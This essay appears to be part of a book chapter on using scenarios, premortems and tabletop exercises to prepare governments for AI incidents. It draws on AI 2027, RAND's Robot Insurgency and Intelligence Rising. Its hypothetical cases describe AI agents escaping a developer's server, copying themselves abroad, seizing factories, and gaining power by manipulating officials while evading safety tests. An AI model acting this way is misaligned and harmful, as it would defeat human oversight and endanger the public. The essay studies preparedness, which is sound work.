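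Both sides agree that people make the error much less often when they estimate how many cases out of a total fit a description, but they disagree about why. Tversky and Kahneman thought that counting helps people see that one group contains the other, while Hertwig and Gigerenzer thought that "how many" is less ambiguous than "how probable". Either way, an organiser should ask "out of 1,000 ministries in our position, how many would see an escape within 18 months?", and then how many of those escapes would follow her story.

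### Detailed storylines in energy forecasting

In 2008 two energy researchers applied these findings to long-range projections of energy demand and carbon dioxide emissions. Analysts in that field often write a few detailed storylines about plausible futures, without assigning probabilities, in the hope of widening people's sense of what could happen. The researchers argued that these storylines are more likely to narrow it. Adding detail makes a storyline seem more probable to most readers and makes it harder for them to imagine other routes to the same outcome. Analysts had also been consistently overconfident in past energy projections. The researchers drew on general psychology and did not measure the effect of energy scenarios, so their argument is a reasoned warning.

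The second half of the warning matters most for the ministry. Officials who have spent a day thinking about a test server may give little thought to an agent that leaves through a customer's account. Tversky and Kahneman made the related point that scenarios lead people to favour outcomes that follow from a sequence of likely steps over equally probable outcomes that could come about in many unlikely ways. The success of a containment plan makes one clear story. The plan could also fail in dozens of ways that each seem too unlikely to write down, but together they may be as probable as success.

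### The case for detail

A vague premise has its own cost, because people can agree on a policy without noticing that it would not work. The AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, argued in October 2025 that anyone who proposes an AI policy should try to write a plausible scenario in which the policy makes things better. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* lists six weaknesses that this can expose:

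- The proposal may be little more than an appeal to good values, such as a call for "democratic" AI development with no account of who would do what.
- It may depend on a bad analogy. Retraining helped workers in earlier waves of automation, but it won't help if AI can also do the jobs they retrain for.
- Its supporters may not have asked what happens next. A country that wins a race to advanced AI still has to decide what to do with its lead.
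- It may assume that others will ignore their own incentives, for example that governments will not look for ways out of a treaty.
- Its parts may be inconsistent with one another or with the author's own forecasts.
- It may miss the main problem. A law on liability does little about a developer that keeps a dangerous model in-house because a rival is two months behind.

The group was writing a story in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development when it realised that much of the technology for checking such an agreement did not exist. It therefore added a crash programme earlier in the story to build that technology, and changed its real policy priorities to match.

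The ministry could test a reporting rule in this way. Suppose developers must report an escape within 24 hours of discovering it. In the scenario, an agent escapes on Friday evening and an engineer mistakes its traffic for a backup. The developer discovers the escape late on Saturday and reports it on Sunday morning. The developer has obeyed the rule, but the agent has been spreading for 36 hours. The developer also has a reason to put off investigating, because the 24 hours begin only when it discovers the escape. An official who read only the rule could easily miss both problems.

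This argument does not depend on how probable the weekend is. One realistic case is enough to show that the rule has a gap, just as one input that crashes a program shows that it has a bug. But one case in which a policy works does not show that the policy is good. The AI Futures Project treats having such a case as a minimum requirement and recommends policies that would also work in many other plausible futures. It also warns that a scenario can anchor its authors and make them overconfident, and that readers cannot tell which details matter.

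In 2026 the group published its policy scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which describes a way to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. When announcing an interview about it with the group's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, Lawfare mentioned that he had already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers were to adopt the plan. A detailed story can show how a plan would work if governments adopted it, but not whether they will.

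### AI 2027 and its critics

The group was already known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a forecast in the same form. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI agents take over its research during 2027. China steals one of the company's models, the United States and China race each other, and the story splits into two endings. The group wrote the scenario forward one period at a time, then discarded the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

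*AI 2027* describes its scenario as a best guess and as one of many possible futures, but neither phrase gives a probability. Scott Alexander, one of its authors, was more specific on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. His post *Introducing AI 2027* calls it roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario", which implies about a one-in-five chance that AI would develop at least that fast. The chance of everything in the story happening, including the theft and the race, was necessarily lower, because that figure covers only speed.

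Alexander also explained that 2027 was Kokotajlo's mode, the single most likely year, while his median had moved to 2028 during the writing. The rest of the team had later medians. The two measures can easily differ. Suppose a forecaster gives 5% to 2026, 25% to 2027, 20% to 2028, 10% to 2029 and 40% to later years or never. Her mode is 2027 and her median is 2028, but she gives the event only a 30% chance of happening by the end of 2027. The team kept the story in 2027 partly because, as Alexander admitted, changing it would have been annoying. Revising a story takes much more work than revising a number. In November 2025 the team added a note to the scenario explaining the difference between the mode and the median.

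Critics objected to the story's structure and style. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports the sceptics' view that individually plausible steps can add up to an implausible whole. Supporters reply that a concrete story forces critics to say which step they doubt. Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, called it "undeniably vivid", with flourishes that reminded him of a thriller. Max Harms, in *Thoughts on AI 2027*, published by the American AI safety institute MIRI, thought the story unrealistically smooth. He compared its step-by-step method to planning a building project, where people routinely underestimate how long the work will take. He thought wars, regulation and scandals would interrupt real events, and that such shocks could slow AI down more than lucky breaks could speed it up.

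In *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, the group answered the point about shocks with the example of a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest, each with a 30% chance. A writer who always chooses the likelier development would leave out all three. But if they are independent, the chance that none happens is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%, so at least one is likely. The group said this was part of why its median was later than its mode.

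The reply explains the dates, but it also concedes the critics' point about the story. A world without shocks is itself a combination of events, even though the scenario never mentions it. The ministry's writer makes a similar choice if her story has no strike, power cut or election during the week of the escape.

Events have since supported the forecast of speed better than many of the details. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they raised to about 75% in July. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but the best score on a software engineering test by mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%.

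The team's forecasts moved later and then earlier again. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They defined a superhuman AI researcher as AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Their main reason was an estimate by METR, which measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate and that AI might account for about 80% of the increase. On those figures, the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier,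 the chance of such a large speed-up by November had been below 4% even in the team's most aggressive model.

Many outsiders had erred in the other direction. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. He found that AI experts had underestimated it, and superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated it most.

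The conjunction criticism was therefore correct about the whole story, but it was not a good reason to dismiss the forecast of rapid progress, which could come true without the theft, the race or OpenBrain. Readers in 2025 needed to consider the probability of that forecast separately from the probability of the plot. The authors helped by publishing their dates separately, but readers who saw only the story could not have worked out those dates.

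### Two premises for the same escape

The ministry can separate them in advance by writing two premises. The bare one is the sentence it started with:

> Within the next 18 months, an AI agent spreads beyond its developer's control, and the developer and the authorities need a week to contain it.

The detailed one is a briefing for the players:

> At 19:40 on a Friday in March, an AI agent escapes from a developer's misconfigured test server and copies itself to rented machines in three countries. The engineer on call mistakes the traffic for a backup. The developer discovers the escape late on Saturday and calls the ministry at 08:00 on Sunday. It is now 08:15, and the agent is still spreading.

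Only the facilitator knows that containment will take a week. The second premise is a special case of the first. Its probability is at most 0.2%, compared with 3% for the first, and specifying the exact day and times lowers it further.

Estimates of likelihood should use the bare premise, because it covers every route by which an agent might escape. It also lets the officials suggest routes the writer missed. Someone other than the writer should make the estimate, ideally before reading the briefing. *Dark Speculation* (2025) recommends a similar division of labour for AI catastrophes, in which one group writes the narratives and another, working like insurance underwriters, estimates their probabilities and losses. The paper argues that the second group can then be sceptical of a frightening story that seems probable at first but on closer analysis has almost no chance of happening.

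The detailed premise is better for finding gaps in procedure. At 08:15 on a Sunday, somebody has to answer the telephone, decide whether this is an emergency and find someone with the authority to disconnect a data centre. Given the bare premise, officials could say that "the ministry would coordinate the response" and never discover that there is no weekend deputy. To check which findings depend on the details, the organiser can move the call to a Tuesday morning and ask the main questions again. The lack of a weekend deputy no longer matters, but the developer has still taken a day and a half to report.

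When the ministry decides what to buy, it should use the total probability of the cases in which a measure would help. The agreement with cloud companies would help in any escape, so its figure is 3%. An alarm on developers' test servers would help only if the agent escapes through one, so its figure is 60% of 3%, or 1.8%. The 0.2% would apply to a measure that helps only if all five details are true, and the ministry is unlikely to want one.

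## Running the exercise and judging what it found

At 08:15 on the Sunday in the ministry's scenario, the facilitator reads out the developer's call and asks the fifteen officials what they will do. Nobody may argue about whether the agent could have escaped, so the officials have to turn a general intention, such as disconnecting the data centre, into a decision about who will do what, and when.

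If they cannot make that choice, they may lack information (which other data centres hold copies of the agent), authority (who may sign the order) or a tool (a way to cut off one customer's machines without cutting off a hospital's). The facilitator should ask which they lack, because the ministry can grant authority with a letter but may need two years and a team of engineers to build a tool.

Officials can also spend a session finding problems that the scenario writer invented, and on a list these look much like real ones. Psychologists have run controlled experiments on whether assuming a failure helps people find problems, but organisers of AI exercises have mostly published what their players said, which is harder to interpret.

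### Experiments on assuming failure

In a premortem, people assume that a plan has already failed and list the reasons. The psychologist Gary Klein recommended it in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007) as a way to make it safe for worried colleagues to speak up during planning. The leader briefs the team on the plan and announces that it has failed spectacularly. Each member works alone to write down every reason they can think of. They then take turns reading out one reason each, starting with the project manager. The manager uses the full list to strengthen the plan.

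One of Klein's examples is a military project to write software for planning air campaigns. During the premortem, a team member who had said nothing until then pointed out that the algorithms would not run efficiently on laptops in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that solved the problem but had been reluctant to mention it. The team member and the developers had this information before the premortem, so the assumption of failure helped by giving them an occasion to share it.

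Klein supported the method with a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington on prospective hindsight, which means imagining that a future event has already occurred. He wrote that prospective hindsight "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". But according to *The premortem*, an online chapter that compares Klein's sentence with the original research, people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons than people who considered that it might happen. Mitchell and her colleagues did not assess the quality of the reasons, so they could not have found that people became better at identifying correct ones.

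Klein's version has spread. *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) cites both papers for a 30% increase in the ability to identify reasons for future outcomes. It leaves out "correctly", but it still treats a longer list as a greater ability. If the ministry's officials would normally think of ten reasons why containment might fail, and four of those described real weaknesses, a 30% increase would give them thirteen reasons. The 1989 result does not show how many of the three added reasons would describe real weaknesses.

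Later experiments measured other outcomes, most often confidence. In 2010, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins asked 178 university students to assess a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak, using one of five methods. The premortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group. In *Premortem* (2020), Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott gave 53 students a plan for responding to a possible breach of their university's email system. Students who imagined that the plan had failed lost more confidence than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task. In a second experiment, with 43 students, doing the premortem alone or in groups made no significant difference, though a sample that small could easily miss a moderate difference.

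Losing confidence is an improvement only for people who were overconfident, and these students never carried out the plans. An experiment by Gallop and Bischoff, published in 2016 and also described in *The premortem*, is more relevant to the ministry. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six. Half the teams learned to do a premortem and half learned ordinary brainstorming. Each team then had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. Senior academics who did not know which method each team had used scored the risks for creativity and plausibility. They counted a risk as good if it scored above 70 on both.

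The premortem teams found significantly more good risks and were better at finding the surprising problems that had occurred in the real project on which the researchers based the case. The second result matters more because experts may give high plausibility scores to risks they already have in mind, while the project's history is a check that does not depend on their opinion. However, this evidence comes from only one project, and a torpedo fuse is much better understood than an escaped AI agent.

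There is also some evidence that premortems improve performance. In *Premortem light* (2016), 48 members of a US officer-training programme worked in small teams on six unfamiliar field challenges, using a short premortem for three and their usual way of checking plans for the other three. With the premortem they planned better and made fewer errors, and they took no longer overall. *Improving Planning*, a thesis on the technique, describes 52 Army cadets who also did six timed field exercises, half of them with a premortem. The two accounts are similar enough that they may describe the same experiment, so the thesis does not count as independent confirmation.

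*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports the least encouraging result. Across three preregistered studies and a pilot, 2,345 people predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves a health goal or solved anagrams. Those who imagined a bad outcome became less confident, especially compared with people who imagined a good one. But they blamed things outside their control, such as luck or the weather, more, and they did no more to improve their results. In three of the four studies the researchers paid for good results, so most participants had a reason to try.

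Officials who imagine a failed containment can also blame convenient outside causes, such as a careless developer or an extremely clever AI. After each reason, a facilitator can ask what the ministry itself could have done by the Friday before. If nobody has an answer, the reason may still be true, but the ministry can't act on it.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

In an AI tabletop, participants usually assume an event outside the organisation and consider how people would respond, whereas in a premortem they assume that their own plan has failed. RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise is a useful example because Smith and colleagues recorded who took part, what they knew in each turn and, for many requests, how many groups made them.

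RAND held the four two-hour sessions over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Players needed no preparation, so that the team could repeat the exercise with different people. The sessions had 50 participants in all, with 11 to 14 in each. Seventeen were current or former US government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Everyone in the last session was a current or former official, while nine of the 12 people in the third were junior analysts.

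1. The facilitator, as National Security Advisor, opens a meeting of the National Security Council. Players represent their department's interests but need not imitate the person who really holds the post.
2. In turn 1, an expert briefs them on the cyberattack, which has struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies. Other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. The players ask questions, agree on objectives and advise the President.
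3. In turn 2, a week later, they learn that AI agents are responsible and have begun taking over factories. The agents do not communicate, and nobody knows what they want.
4. The facilitator asks the players to reconsider their earlier advice. In some sessions, players also work backwards to what someone could have done before the crisis.
5. RAND analysts who watched the session go through a notetaker's record and pick out the main issues, the capabilities players wanted and the plans they thought somebody should write in advance. They include needs that the discussion only implied.

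In turn 1, players wanted above all to know who had attacked. If China had done it, they would treat it as an act of war and deploy forces to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they would want China in a broad coalition. If an AI agent had done it, they would need China's help within days to lock down networks. They could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation, so they looked for steps that would be right whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered.

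Once the facilitator told participants that AI agents were responsible, their requests changed. They wanted to know what the agents were trying to achieve, how to communicate with them, who had built them and whether their release was an accident. They also wanted rules of engagement for an opponent that exists mainly on computers. Their ideas for fighting back ranged from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area.

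| What players asked for | When | Number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| A fast way to establish who was behind the attack | Turn 1 | All four |
| A way to shut down the riskiest machines without shutting down all of them | Turn 1 | All four |
| A means of attacking the rogue agents | Turn 2 | All four |
| Backup systems for critical infrastructure | Turn 2 | All four |
| International cooperation, including a back channel to China | Mainly turn 2 | All four |
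| A plan for communicating with the public | Both turns | Two |
| Communications that the agents could not compromise | Turn 2 | One |

Telling the players who was responsible got them to questions they would not otherwise have reached, because they would not have planned how to talk to an AI agent while they still suspected China. It also removed one of the hardest decisions in the crisis, which is how sure a government needs to be before it shares its network vulnerabilities with a country it suspected a week earlier. A real government might have to make that decision during months without confirmation. An organiser who wants to study it could use a different second turn, in which the intelligence agencies give a 60% probability that rogue agents are responsible and a 30% probability that China is.

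### Separating findings from the script

After a session like this, the organiser has a list of gaps and needs to know which of them tell her something about the world outside the scenario. She can ask four things about each gap:

1. Did the writer put it into the scenario?
2. Did it recur in other groups and other scenarios?
3. Could someone have found it by reading documents?
4. Did anyone act on it?

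To answer the first question, she can ask whether a competent group could have finished the session without reporting the gap. In RAND's scenario for turn 1, the US government is struggling to attribute the attack, and one of the main findings is that the government needs to attribute attacks faster. The players could hardly have concluded anything else. But the scenario did not determine what players would say about civilians. In the two runs that discussed the public's role, some players wanted people to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment needed for the recovery. The players did not reach agreement in either run. Their disagreement is a better finding than the need for faster attribution, although it is less prominent in the results.

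The same problem affects RAND's largest published set of runs. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, a virus designed with AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Participants named better biological surveillance and early warning as the highest priority, but almost any group that had just been through a fictional pandemic would ask for that, with or without AI. A more informative finding is that their recommendations depended on whether they favoured restricting AI models or concentrating on the people who might misuse them, a judgement the script left open.

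Sometimes the writer supplies a situation but not the reaction to it. In the German, Dutch and French exercises that Shamir and colleagues describe, the second turn introduced an equally capable rival to FlowGPT with few safeguards. The rival was an open-weight model, which anyone could download and run, so the governments lost the influence they had had over FlowGPT's developer. When officials said that open-weight models are harder to control, they were largely repeating what the designers had told them. But the designers had not decided how hard officials would find it to act against a developer their own government had backed, when doing so meant admitting a mistake. That difficulty is a finding because the officials could have acted at once.

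Rules can shape results as much as a story can. In Intelligence Rising, teams representing governments and technology companies compete over many years of game time to develop advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* lists the theft of AI models or research secrets among the most common events in the 43 games. But the rules give every team "cyber power" to spend, so theft is always an option. The facilitators also report that no team ever delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that option in almost every game. The rules set conditions for winning, however, and a team that wants to win a four-hour game has less to lose by deploying than a company whose product might cause a disaster.

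In one of the AI Futures Project's games, the AIs gained power largely by advising every important person and exploiting quarrels among them. How well that works depends on how persuasive the game allows AIs to be, and one player doubted afterwards that real AIs would be that persuasive. The companies' safety tests in the same game had missed the AI's power-seeking because they mainly checked for flagrant misconduct that this AI would not have committed. Engineers can check whether their real tests have the same weakness, whether or not they believe the rest of the story.

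Outsiders can check whether a gap found in an exercise was written into the scenario only if they know the scenario. In 2024 CISA held a four-hour exercise on an AI incident at Microsoft's offices in Virginia, with more than 50 experts. It did not disclose what the incident was, which is standard practice according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). Organisers who must keep a scenario secret can still publish a list of the problems they built into it. They should write the list before the session, because afterwards it is easy to forget which problems they had planned.

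### How much repetition counts for

A gap that several groups report is less likely to be a quirk of one group, but a gap that only one group reports may still be real. If four groups each have an independent 50% chance of noticing a real gap, there is a 25% chance that exactly one will mention it and a 6% chance that none will. Only one of RAND's four groups pointed out that agents spread throughout the world's networks would probably have compromised the telephones too. That group was right within the scenario, and the others had missed something important. Recurrence mainly measures how easily people notice a gap, and Schelling thought this was one of the things games were good for finding out.

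Repetition also counts for less when the sessions are not independent. Intelligence Rising was played 43 times and Robot Insurgency only four, but the same three people helped design Intelligence Rising, facilitated all 43 games, shared lessons with each other and wrote up the results. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the games and acknowledge that they may have pushed the stories in particular directions. At least 39 of the games also included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so, and these players may have arrived with similar expectations. RAND made small changes to Robot Insurgency between runs to sharpen the discussion. This makes sense as a way to improve the sessions, but it may have steered later groups towards what earlier groups had found.

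The evidence is stronger when the same gap appears in different scenarios. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario with no attack. China starts a $200 billion programme to build, within 12 months, artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. An American company then says it has already built AGI and asks the government for support. Players found they could not advise the President without judging whether such technical claims were true, and they wanted the government to be able to judge them.

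Robot Insurgency players also wanted the government to be able to analyse AI models quickly, and noted that most of the experts work for private companies. The European officials had to rely on a developer's assessment of its own product. So players in three scenarios, on two continents, found that governments could not evaluate AI systems themselves. All three exercises used RAND's "Day After" format, which may have contributed to the similarity. RAND could test this further with the comparison across all its scenarios that Girven promised in October 2025. RAND has since run hundreds of simulations, according to its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*.

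### What a reader could have found, and what happened next

Before the session, the organiser can ask a colleague who will not attend to spend a day reading the ministry's emergency plan, staff rota and agreements with developers, and to list every gap she finds. If the exercise finds ten real gaps and she has already listed eight of them, the exercise has added two gaps for a day of fifteen officials' time. She would find that there is no weekend deputy, for example, because the rota shows it.

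She could probably also tell from a plan that it lacks agreed crisis thresholds, the gap that troubled the European officials, but not how much time officials would lose without them. An exercise can show how badly a known gap would hamper the response to a crisis, which may persuade someone to close it. But if the organiser is running the exercise to persuade people, they should not present the gap as a discovery.

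Whether an exercise was worth holding depends largely on whether anyone acts on the gaps it finds, although that doesn't show whether the gaps are real. Smith and colleagues end with plans for more runs, not with a change that an agency has made. Experiments by Gandhi and colleagues give reason to doubt that changes will follow, since people who listed reasons for failure did no more about them than anyone else. A ministry might also act on a gap that the scenario itself created, for example by buying an expensive attribution system because the writer left the attacker's name out of turn 1.

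The ministry's own results might look like this after it has repeated the exercise with a second group and moved the developer's call to a Tuesday morning:

| Gap | In the script? | Recurred? | In the documents? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer took 36 hours to report the escape | Yes | Yes, because the script did not change | No | Change the reporting rule if its wording allows the delay, but draw no conclusion about how developers behave |
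| No deputy at weekends | No | Only on the Sunday | Yes | Appoint one, and read the rota first next time |
| The ministry and the central bank each expected the other to warn the banks | No | Yes, in both groups and on both days | No | Agree who does it and check again in three months |
| Officials wanted their own laboratory for analysing AI models | Partly, since the script made them depend on the developer | Yes | Partly | Estimate the cost and the likelihood before deciding |

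The confusion over who warns the banks is the exercise's best result. The writer had not planned it, and it was not visible in the documents because each organisation's plan made sense on its own. It is also easy to fix. The exercise is weaker evidence for the laboratory, which may still be a good idea, because a scenario about an escaped agent could have made almost anyone want one.

### When players dispute the premise

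Jones wanted players to save their objections to a scenario until the critique after the game. That rule works for an official who says that AI agents will never be able to escape, because nothing she could do in the next hour depends on whether she is right. The facilitator can write the objection down, promise to return to it and ask what she would do if an agent did escape.

Other objections contain information about the organisation, and they are worth recording if they name something that can be checked. Suppose an official says at 08:20 that the agent could not have copied itself to rented machines, because the developer's hosting company cuts off any server that sends so much unusual traffic. The facilitator should tell the group to assume that the cut-off failed, and after the session someone should check whether it exists. The ministry will learn either that it has a safeguard its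 plan does not mention, or that at least one official has been relying on protection that isn't there.

Players may also doubt what their characters have been told, which is part of their job. In Two Moonshots, players heard that a company claimed to have built AGI, not that it had built it. Officials in a real crisis would have to decide whether to believe such a claim. If the facilitator had ruled the question out of order, Predd and colleagues would have lost one of their main findings. The ministry's officials might similarly ask how the developer knows that it is dealing with a spreading AI agent and not a human intruder using stolen passwords. To handle such questions consistently, the writer should decide in advance which statements are facts of the scenario and which are reports that may be wrong.

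A recurring objection is harder to interpret. Players of Intelligence Rising often rejected a future in which a single company becomes rich enough to control what happens to everyone else. The facilitators thought that the players might be taking a realistic view of how markets work, or might have trouble imagining extreme outcomes, and cited the East India Company's power in the eighteenth century as a precedent. Either explanation could be right, but if organisers can put any objection down to a lack of imagination, they can never learn from one that their premise is wrong. They should ask each objector which step would fail. If several people who know the subject independently give the same answer, for example that governments would break up the company long before it became so powerful, the writer should defend that step with evidence or change it.

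The number of people who object does not settle the matter, so the organiser should also record their reasons. Later events can show which reasons were mistaken. The designers of Intelligence Rising made AI advance faster in the game than their own median estimates, partly so that players would consider that possibility. Those estimates would have supported a player who called the pace unrealistic in 2020, so the objection was reasonable at the time. By 2024 the designers had found that the faster pace was closer to what happened. The games provided no evidence for that pace, since the designers had chosen it.

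### What nobody can conclude without a control group

Gallop and Bischoff compared premortems with brainstorming on the same problem, so they could say that premortems helped. The AI exercises had no such comparison. Fifty people with a professional interest in AI and national security might have listed many of the same gaps if RAND had asked them, without a scenario, what the government would need in a large AI-enabled cyberattack. Nobody knows how many of the requests came from assuming the event had happened.

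Comparing the two turns of Robot Insurgency is no substitute for a control group, because the same people played both, always in the same order, and had already discussed the crisis at length before they learned about the rogue agents. Players may have made some requests in turn 2 because they had warmed up or grown more alarmed. RAND could separate these effects from the effect of the news by telling some groups about the agents from the start.

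Single games are even weaker evidence about causes. In one AI Futures Project game, an alarmed and competent US government led an agreement to pause AI development, and the humans won easily. In another, China was the alarmed and competent government, and the AIs won easily. A reasonable explanation is that China had less computing power and less international influence, and could not persuade even Brazil to support its proposal. But if a coin toss had decided each game, this pair of results would still have come up a quarter of the time. The player in charge of the AIs also draws their goals partly by chance, and Kokotajlo thought China could have played more boldly.

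Players' requests don't show that what they asked for would have helped. Every Robot Insurgency group wanted faster attribution, but no group played with it. Smith and colleagues suggest giving it to players in future runs, or changing the scenario so that the country has already invested in protecting its infrastructure. RAND could test either change by randomly assigning groups to play with or without it and deciding beforehand what would count as a better response.

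Claims about what players learn have the same weakness. The Intelligence Rising facilitators saw large changes in players' beliefs about how far AI might transform the world, but they describe these as impressions formed during and just after the games. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, where the game originated, also surveys players before and after they play. The first purpose listed on CSER's page about the game, *Intelligence Rising*, is to make transformative AI and its risks "feel more plausible". Even if the surveys show that the game does this, they cannot show whether a lecture would have done the same, or whether players' new beliefs are more accurate than their old ones.

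A ministry could run a small trial if several others joined in. Half of them, chosen at random, would assume that the agent has escaped. The rest would spend the same two hours, with the same documents, discussing what problems an escape might cause. Someone who did not know which method produced which list would then check each gap against the actual rotas, contracts and legal powers, and count the real ones. With enough ministries, a third group could play the same Sunday morning with a power cut instead of an escaped agent, which would show how many of the gaps people find only with an AI scenario.

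## How assuming an event makes it seem likelier

An official who put the chance of an escape at 3% before the ministry's exercise may put it at 5% afterwards, even though assuming an escape is not evidence that one will happen. Levine warned of this in 1964, and psychologists have tested it since the 1970s, mostly by asking students to imagine elections, illnesses or events in their own lives. In many of these experiments, people thought an event was more likely after imagining or explaining it. This is called the imagination effect. Other experiments found no rise, and psychologists disagree about the cause. The cause matters to an organiser because she might be able to avoid the effect by writing a duller briefing, but not if the officials' estimates rise as soon as they agree to assume the escape.

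### From elections to invented illnesses

Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either that Jimmy Carter had won or that Gerald Ford had. Those who imagined a Carter victory then thought Carter more likely to win than those who imagined a Ford victory did. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for the college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major bowl, a prestigious end-of-season match. But imagining a good season had no such effect on their predictions of the team's record.

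In 1982, Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter asked people to imagine winning a contest or being arrested for a crime. Participants came to believe more strongly that the event they imagined could happen to them. The researchers also asked homeowners to imagine watching and enjoying cable television. These homeowners were later more likely to subscribe than others who had only received information about it.

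A homeowner who imagines enjoying cable television can make the prediction come true by subscribing, so her higher estimate may be accurate. Carroll's election is closer to the ministry's case, because a student could do almost nothing about the result, just as an official cannot make an agent escape by imagining it. But the election was close, and a student's estimate could easily move from 45% to 55%. The experiment does not show how far imagining an event would move an estimate that starts at 3%.

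Imagining can also lower an estimate. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985) told students that an illness was spreading on their campus. Some students read about symptoms that are easy to picture, such as headaches and aching muscles, and others about symptoms that are hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Compared with students who had only read the description, those who imagined catching the easily pictured illness thought they were more likely to catch it, and those who tried to imagine catching the other thought they were less likely to.

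Players in an exercise usually go over the same event several times. In *Get Real*, Szpunar and Schacter (2013) tested the effect of such repetition on 30 students. Each student listed familiar people, places and objects, which the researchers combined at random into prompts, such as a particular friend, Fenway Park and a mobile phone. For each of 90 prompts, the student spent 12.5 seconds imagining a positive, negative or neutral encounter that might happen within five years. A day later, the students imagined half of these events three more times. After a ten-minute break, they imagined all 90 again and rated how plausible each was, from 1 to 5.

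| Kind of event | Average rating if imagined once that day | Average rating if imagined four times that day |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 2.47 | 2.81 |
| Negative | 2.27 | 2.77 |
| Neutral | 2.66 | 2.79 |

The rises were statistically significant for positive and negative events but not for neutral ones. An AI exercise resembles the negative events, because the officials meet the same alarming escape in the briefing, the session and the report. However, the students rated plausibility, not probability. Szpunar and Schacter chose plausibility because they thought likelihood estimates for such novel events might all be too low to show a difference. Estimates for an escape that starts at 3% could have the same problem.

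### Experiments that found little or nothing

In 2003, researchers ran two experiments by postal questionnaire, with 334 and 328 people, asking them to imagine and explain either getting heart disease or eating less fat. The exercise was more successful at changing expectations about diet than about heart disease. An AI escape is more like heart disease, since it is unwelcome and nobody chooses it. In a COVID-19 study, imagining a personal story of infection raised perceived risk only among older adults.

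The most recent experiment found that picturing a goal did not immediately make it seem likelier. In *The effects of episodic simulation on the cognitive and emotional expectancies*, Anderson, Clayton McClure and colleagues (2026) asked 187 students to rate, from 0 to 6, how likely they were to achieve their nine most important goals. One group then pictured achieving each goal three times, for 15 seconds each time. The other groups pictured unrelated pleasant events, pictured neutral scenes or searched for rotated letters. Immediately afterwards, none of the imagery tasks had made the goals seem likelier than the letter search had. Ten minutes later, the students who had pictured their goals rated success 0.31 points lower than the letter searchers did, after adjustments for starting ratings and other differences.

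The adjustment for emotion probably explains most of the fall. The researchers compared the groups as if both had found their tasks equally emotional, but the students who pictured their goals rated their task 4.41 out of 6 for emotion on average, against 0.94 for the letter search. In the same analysis, each extra point of emotion went with a likelihood rating 0.08 points higher, so the difference in emotion accounts for about 0.28 points (3.47 × 0.08), which almost cancels the fall. The safest conclusion is that picturing the goals made little difference in either direction. The researchers had not registered their analysis in advance, and they tested six kinds of rating at two times, which made a significant result more likely to occur by chance.

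Anderson and colleagues point out that the students had probably imagined these goals before, and that they were already confident, with average ratings between 4.6 and 5.0. If that explains the result, an exercise should have less effect on a specialist who has thought about escaping agents for years than on an official who first hears of them in the briefing.

### Why imagining raises estimates

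Carroll and Sherman and colleagues favoured the availability heuristic as the explanation, meaning that people judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. A student who has just pictured Carter's victory can easily picture it again and takes that ease as a sign that Carter will win. The explanation fits the illness result well, because students who struggled to imagine the illness with hard-to-picture symptoms thought it less likely.

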